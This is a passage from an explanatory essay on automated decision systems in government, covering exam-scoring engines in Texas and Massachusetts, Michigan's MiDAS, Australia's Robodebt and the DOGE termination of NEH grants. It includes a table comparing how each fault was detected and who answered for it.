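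In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. A more accurate AI judge wouldn't have fixed any of these faults. The government couldn't shift responsibility to ChatGPT either, because, McMahon wrote, it was the government's "chosen instrument" (quoted in the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*). The court permanently blocked the terminations but didn't order the government to pay the grants immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

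### Who noticed and who answered

| Case | What experts did before | What check remained | Who detected the problem | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAAR, Texas | Trained people marked every written answer | People scored about 28%; paid re-marking | School districts (the cause is disputed) | The state raised some scores; a court dismissed the districts' claims |
| MCAS, Massachusetts | Trained people marked every essay | People re-scored 10% in grades 3–8 | A teacher | The state and its contractor corrected the scores |
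| MiDAS, Michigan | Staff decided whether a claimant had committed fraud | None for many cases | Claimants, then a review that a congressman requested | The state paid refunds and a settlement; the director was moved |
| Robodebt, Australia | Officers investigated and could obtain payslips | The recipient's own reply | Recipients, their lawyers and a tribunal member | The government paid; 12 officials were found in breach of their code |
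| NEH grants | Scholars, staff and a council reviewed applications | The acting chairman's objections, which DOGE rejected | Grantees, through a lawsuit | The government lost in court |

In all five cases, the people who reported the problems were outside the process and had evidence or expertise that those running it lacked or ignored, such as the pupil's essay, a payslip or knowledge of the research. The exam problems surfaced within weeks because schools received the scores and could compare them with the answers. The benefit problems took years to surface because a claimant with the right payslip could dispute one debt but couldn't see that thousands of others had the same fault.

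Institutions paid for most of the corrections, and few individuals faced consequences. The amount of human review that remained doesn't explain which problems lasted longest. Texas had people score far more answers than Massachusetts did, but one of its third-grade results is still unexplained.

Faults that staff catch early seldom reach a newspaper, so five well-known cases can't show that internal checks rarely work. Texas provided a counterexample in September 2026, when experts reviewing short exam answers found that the marking rules had been too strict. For example, a correct answer with a spelling mistake might have earned nothing. About 27,200 students gained credit, The Texas Tribune reported, and the scoring engine had marked none of the affected answers.
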